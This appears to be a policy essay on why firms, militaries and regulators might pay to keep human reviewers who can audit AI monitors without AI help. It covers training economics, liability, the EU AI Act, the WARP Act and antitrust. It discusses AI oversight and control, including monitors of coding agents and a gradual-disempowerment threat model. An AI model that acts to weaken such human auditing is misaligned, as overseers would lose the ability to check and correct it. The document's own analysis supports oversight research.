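Over the same drop in the failure rate, the involvement needed to keep skill steady rises from 63% to 67%, so staff need more practice when the firm wants to pay for less.

The model counts a failure only as lost output. A firm that could lose far more than a day's revenue when its monitor fails would have reason to keep more skill. Liability and insurance might strengthen that reason by making the firm pay for harm to other people.

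### When workers can leave

Skilled workers can also take their training to a competitor. Singh and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1962 analysis of general training, which makes a worker more productive at any employer. In a competitive labour market, trained workers can demand wages that reflect the full value of that training, so the firm that provided it recovers nothing. Becker concluded that trainees would pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned, and that firms would share the cost only of training useful to them alone. A reviewer's ability to read logs is mostly general, while knowledge of the quirks of this company's monitor is specific to the firm.

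Becker's argument implies that trainees will pay for training, but only in skills that raise their later wages. A junior engineer has little reason to take a pay cut to protect the public from a failure that may never happen.

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers partly through how much skill the job builds, which can raise investment. In the last period, a single firm would leave all the work to the AI because it has no future to prepare for, but two competing firms may still involve people to attract them.

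A firm that only wants a fallback involves its least skilled workers most, because they learn fastest and are cheapest to train to an adequate level. When firms compete for staff, they tend to favour people just below the AI's level, who reduce output least and whose pay rises most with extra skill. Greater AI capability now increases involvement, because workers have more to learn. Greater reliability can increase or reduce it.

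Mobility doesn't always help. If workers care little about how much skill a job builds, firms invest less than a single firm would, as Becker's reasoning suggests. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one can end up training its workers while the other hires from the same pool and trains no one. The firm that doesn't train earns 3.6% more per worker (7.732 versus 7.465). But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example proves that such a split is possible without showing that it is likely.

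The encouraging result depends on the model's assumption that employers can observe unaided skill and pay more for it. If employers instead pay people for what they produce with AI, a job that includes regular practice without AI does little to raise what they can earn. Competition for staff also benefits engineers who are already good more than novices, so it may preserve today's reviewers without producing their successors.

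### Rivalry between AI developers

An AI developer may worry more about losing time than money. If its agents do much of its research, suspending them for three weeks gives competitors three weeks to catch up. This is easier for a developer with a long lead than for one that is level with a rival. A developer may also tell itself that stopping would be pointless because a less careful company would carry on, but every developer, including the least careful, can say this about the others.

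Most practice doesn't require stopping the agents, because reviewers can work on a copy of the monitor. But if the reviewers fail an exercise or find something they can't explain, the developer may need to pause. If it will do so only when its rivals do, its reserve of reviewers can detect a problem but may not be able to stop it.

### Rivalry between states

Military rivalry can encourage practice without AI. Sen. Mark Kelly's office argues in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* that China and Russia are working to disrupt and disable the AI systems that American forces use. An army therefore has to expect its AI to fail when it needs it most, and it gains an advantage over the enemy by keeping people who can keep fighting without it. For similar reasons, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after dropping them in the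 late 1990s.

This incentive is much stronger for operating by hand than for checking AI. An enemy gives an army good reason to practise with the network down, but less reason to choose a slower AI system that people can audit, or to wait for human approval while the other side's systems act immediately.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about competition to whole societies. They argue that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. Companies and governments that keep people in charge of decisions may lose ground to those that don't, so people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it. Losses in one area could also make losses in another harder to correct. For example, companies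 that no longer needed workers could spend profits lobbying against laws that protect workers.

If this is right, a reserve of ten auditors is far too small a remedy. Workers have had influence because millions of them could withdraw their labour, and a few people who can read logs do not replace that influence. The auditors preserve a way to check whether an AI system is doing what its owners think, but they also need the authority to act on what they find.

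One objection is that AI systems that serve their users faithfully could help people notice and resist a loss of influence. People can also keep legal control without working, as shareholders and retired voters do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that property and voting rights depend on the state continuing to uphold them, and that a state may have less reason to do so if it no longer needs its citizens. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how quickly any of this would happen.

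The objection about faithful AI assumes that people can tell which systems are faithful. If they can check only by asking other AI systems, they depend on the thing they are trying to check. This makes independent auditing more important, even for someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

### Accepting liability as evidence of skill

Customers might pay for a reserve if they could tell which suppliers had one. Bauer argues that AI makes this harder to tell because it makes everyone's finished work look good. He cites a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert of an online labour market, where written applications became much less informative after language models arrived. In their simulation of a market without that information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

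A promise to pay for failures could restore some of the information. A supplier's expected payment per job is

θ × π × (1 − ρ) × Λ

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, ρ is the share of failures that the staff correct, θ is the chance that the client can prove an uncorrected failure, and Λ is what the supplier then pays. Suppose the AI fails on 10% of jobs, clients can prove half of the uncorrected failures, and each proven failure costs the supplier $100,000. A supplier whose staff correct 80% of failures expects to pay $1,000 per job, while one whose staff correct 20% expects to pay $4,000. If clients pay $2,000 more for a job that comes with the promise, only the skilled supplier profits from making it, so clients can take the promise as evidence of skill.

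The law can break this mechanism in several ways. A client will not sue if the case would cost more than the client could win. If only half of failures can be proven, the supplier must pay twice the loss for each proven failure to compensate clients fully on average, but English and American courts may strike down agreed damages that are out of proportion to the interest they protect. If the state or a shared fund pays the claims, the supplier loses little by making mistakes. Some legal systems forbid suppliers from setting their liability too low in standard contracts, so even an unskilled supplier must promise fairly generous compensation.

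In Bauer's calculations, clients could infer skill from the promise over 52% of the range of software suppliers in Britain and 36% in individually negotiated German contracts. The figure is 9% under German standard terms and zero in his American settings. It is also zero in Britain's National Health Service, where a pooled scheme pays negligence claims without charging each provider according to its own risk.

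These percentages are scenarios built from rough inputs, and Bauer does not present them as estimates of any law's effect. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy and publishes a book for practitioners based on this work, so he may benefit if companies take the idea seriously. But the basic logic doesn't depend on his figures. Promising compensation costs a skilled supplier less than an unskilled one, as long as the courts will enforce the promise.

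Liability suits ordinary failures, such as faulty code that a client paid for. It suits a failed monitor less well, because much of the harm may fall on people who have no contract with the company. The harm may also far exceed what the company could pay, and promising to pay more than that adds nothing. Better logs could make failures easier to prove, but people would still need the skill to read them.

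### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer could immediately reward companies for keeping a reserve by charging less to those whose reviewers find planted faults unaided. It would have to base each company's premium on that company's own results, which the National Health Service scheme does not do. Serious monitor failures are also too rare for an insurer to learn the right premium from past claims, so it might charge everyone a high price or refuse to cover such failures. In American nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act has limited reactor owners' liability since 1957, so operators' practice has depended much more on licensing than on the threat of unlimited damages.

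A large buyer can act sooner. A government department could refuse to buy AI services from any company whose staff fail a test on its monitor with AI switched off. A $50 million contract with a 10% profit margin would earn the company $5 million, more than enough to cover a $2.17 million reserve for a year. The department would have to run the test itself or appoint someone independent to do it. It would also have to turn down the best product on the market if that supplier failed, which would be hard if it needed the product urgently.

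The state could also pay for the reviewers. If five companies shared a team that cost $2.17 million a year, each would pay $434,000, although the team would know each monitor less well than a company's own staff would. Public funding is not necessarily secure, either. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office assigned in 2022 to oversee the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

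### Licences and the EU AI Act

A licence is the most direct way to stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the cost, because none of them can legally operate without meeting the same requirement. Airlines compete on price, but none can save money by using pilots who have not made the required landings. Customers may pay a little more as a result. The protection is weaker against foreign competitors under looser rules, and AI services cross borders more easily than reactors do.

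The European Union's AI Act comes close to a licence condition for some uses of AI, but it does not require people to practise working without AI. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

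Neither article requires overseers to practise without AI or to retake a test. The World Economic Forum essay similarly argues that Article 14 and Article 4, which requires AI literacy, largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. Overseers could lose the ability to judge when to press the stop button even if the law guarantees that they are able to press it.

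A regulator could read Article 26 more strictly. An overseer who has lost the skill arguably no longer has the necessary competence, so the organisation would be breaking the law even if it once trained that person properly. It could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The regulator would still need evidence that the skill had gone, and an organisation that never tests its overseers will have none. Guidance that required regular tests without AI would make the existing duty much easier to enforce.

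The Act originally scheduled most of these high-risk duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The delay would not add a practice requirement. The high-risk list probably also leaves out the monitors developers use on their own coding agents, where independent checking may matter most.

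The people who enforce the rules need skill as well. The World Economic Forum essay notes that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. If those companies stop training people who can work without AI, the regulator will have nowhere to hire them from.

### A Senate bill on military skills

The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (WARP Act), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Department of Defense to start assessing by August 2027 how AI affects the skills of its personnel. The department would have to identify the military jobs in which lost skills would be hardest to recover, and judge whether current training and certification keep people ready to work when AI is unavailable or under attack.

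The research requirements are good. They would require researchers to measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it and after it is taken away, and how long they take to recover. The Polish colonoscopy study and the study of 747 pilots each lacked some of these measurements. The main difficulty will be finding people who don't yet use AI, since many personnel already do.

The bill asks for recommendations on training, purchasing rules and measures of readiness, but it does not require anybody to practise. Somebody would have to turn the recommendations into orders. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, and the results of the long-term studies two years after that. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, the long-term results would arrive around the end of 2029, by which time the military will probably be using very different AI.

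BillTrack50's *WARP Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress on the separate bill since the Senate referred it to a committee on 4 June. Sen. Mark Kelly's office (2026) says key provisions, including the skills assessment, went into the annual defence bill instead. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of that bill in early December, when it was not yet law.

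### Joint standards and antitrust law

Companies could also agree that each will keep a reserve. The agreement would remove the advantage of skipping the cost, and companies could write it much faster than a legislature could pass a law. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially those that reduce output or raise prices.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

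The suit's claims are only allegations, and they concern a slowdown, not training or tests. A promise to test reviewers twice a year with AI off would probably be easier to defend, because each company could still release what it liked. A promise that nobody will release a model whose monitor people can't audit would be riskier, because it could keep products off the market. But that is the promise that would stop companies in a race from overriding the reviewers. Even a suit that fails can lead company lawyers to advise against joining.

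An independent standards body could reduce the risk by publishing the test openly and letting each company decide whether to adopt it. Companies could send planted faults to that body without discussing prices or release dates with each other. They would be even safer if a government required the test, because they would then be obeying a law.

Congress could also protect particular kinds of cooperation. A 2015 law already allows companies to share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A proposed amendment to the 2027 defence bill, listed on GovInfo, concerns collaboration against AI security risks and uses the 2015 law's definition of antitrust laws. A similar exemption for sharing test cases would be narrow and fairly easy to police. A broad exemption would have less support. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts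 who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Institutions that have kept paying

Airlines, nuclear power stations and the American weapons laboratories have all paid for rarely used human skills for decades. Competition cannot fully explain why other institutions stop, because airlines compete intensely and still meet their minimum level of practice. A lack of competition is not enough to preserve skills either. Britain's government was the only customer for its nuclear submarines and still let the design skills decline. The US government had no rival producer of Fogbank when it let production lapse.

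These institutions differ partly in how soon neglect causes a problem. An airline that lets its pilots' recent experience lapse can't use them on its next flight. A reactor owner needs licensed operators on every shift, and the weapons laboratories have to assess the arsenal every year. Britain and the Fogbank programme had no comparable deadline, so they could save money by neglecting a skill for years before anyone needed it.

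Whether institutions keep up a skill also depends on outside checking and on how much extra work the practice takes. Regulators can count landings and shifts, and pilots and reactor operators meet much of the required minimum in their normal work. By contrast, no binding rule makes airline pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, and they do little of it. The weapons laboratories do much more work solely to preserve judgement, and they depend on a government that wants the arsenal enough to fund it.

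A rule could tie the number of agents an AI developer may run to the number of its reviewers who have recently passed a test without AI help. If half the reviewers let their test results expire, the company would have to suspend some of its agents that week. Managers would then have a reason to protect practice time even if the monitor had worked perfectly for ten years. The regulator would have to set the test itself, or companies would make it easier whenever they wanted more agents. It would also have to apply the rule to foreign developers that sell in its market, since they would otherwise gain whatever the domestic companies lost.
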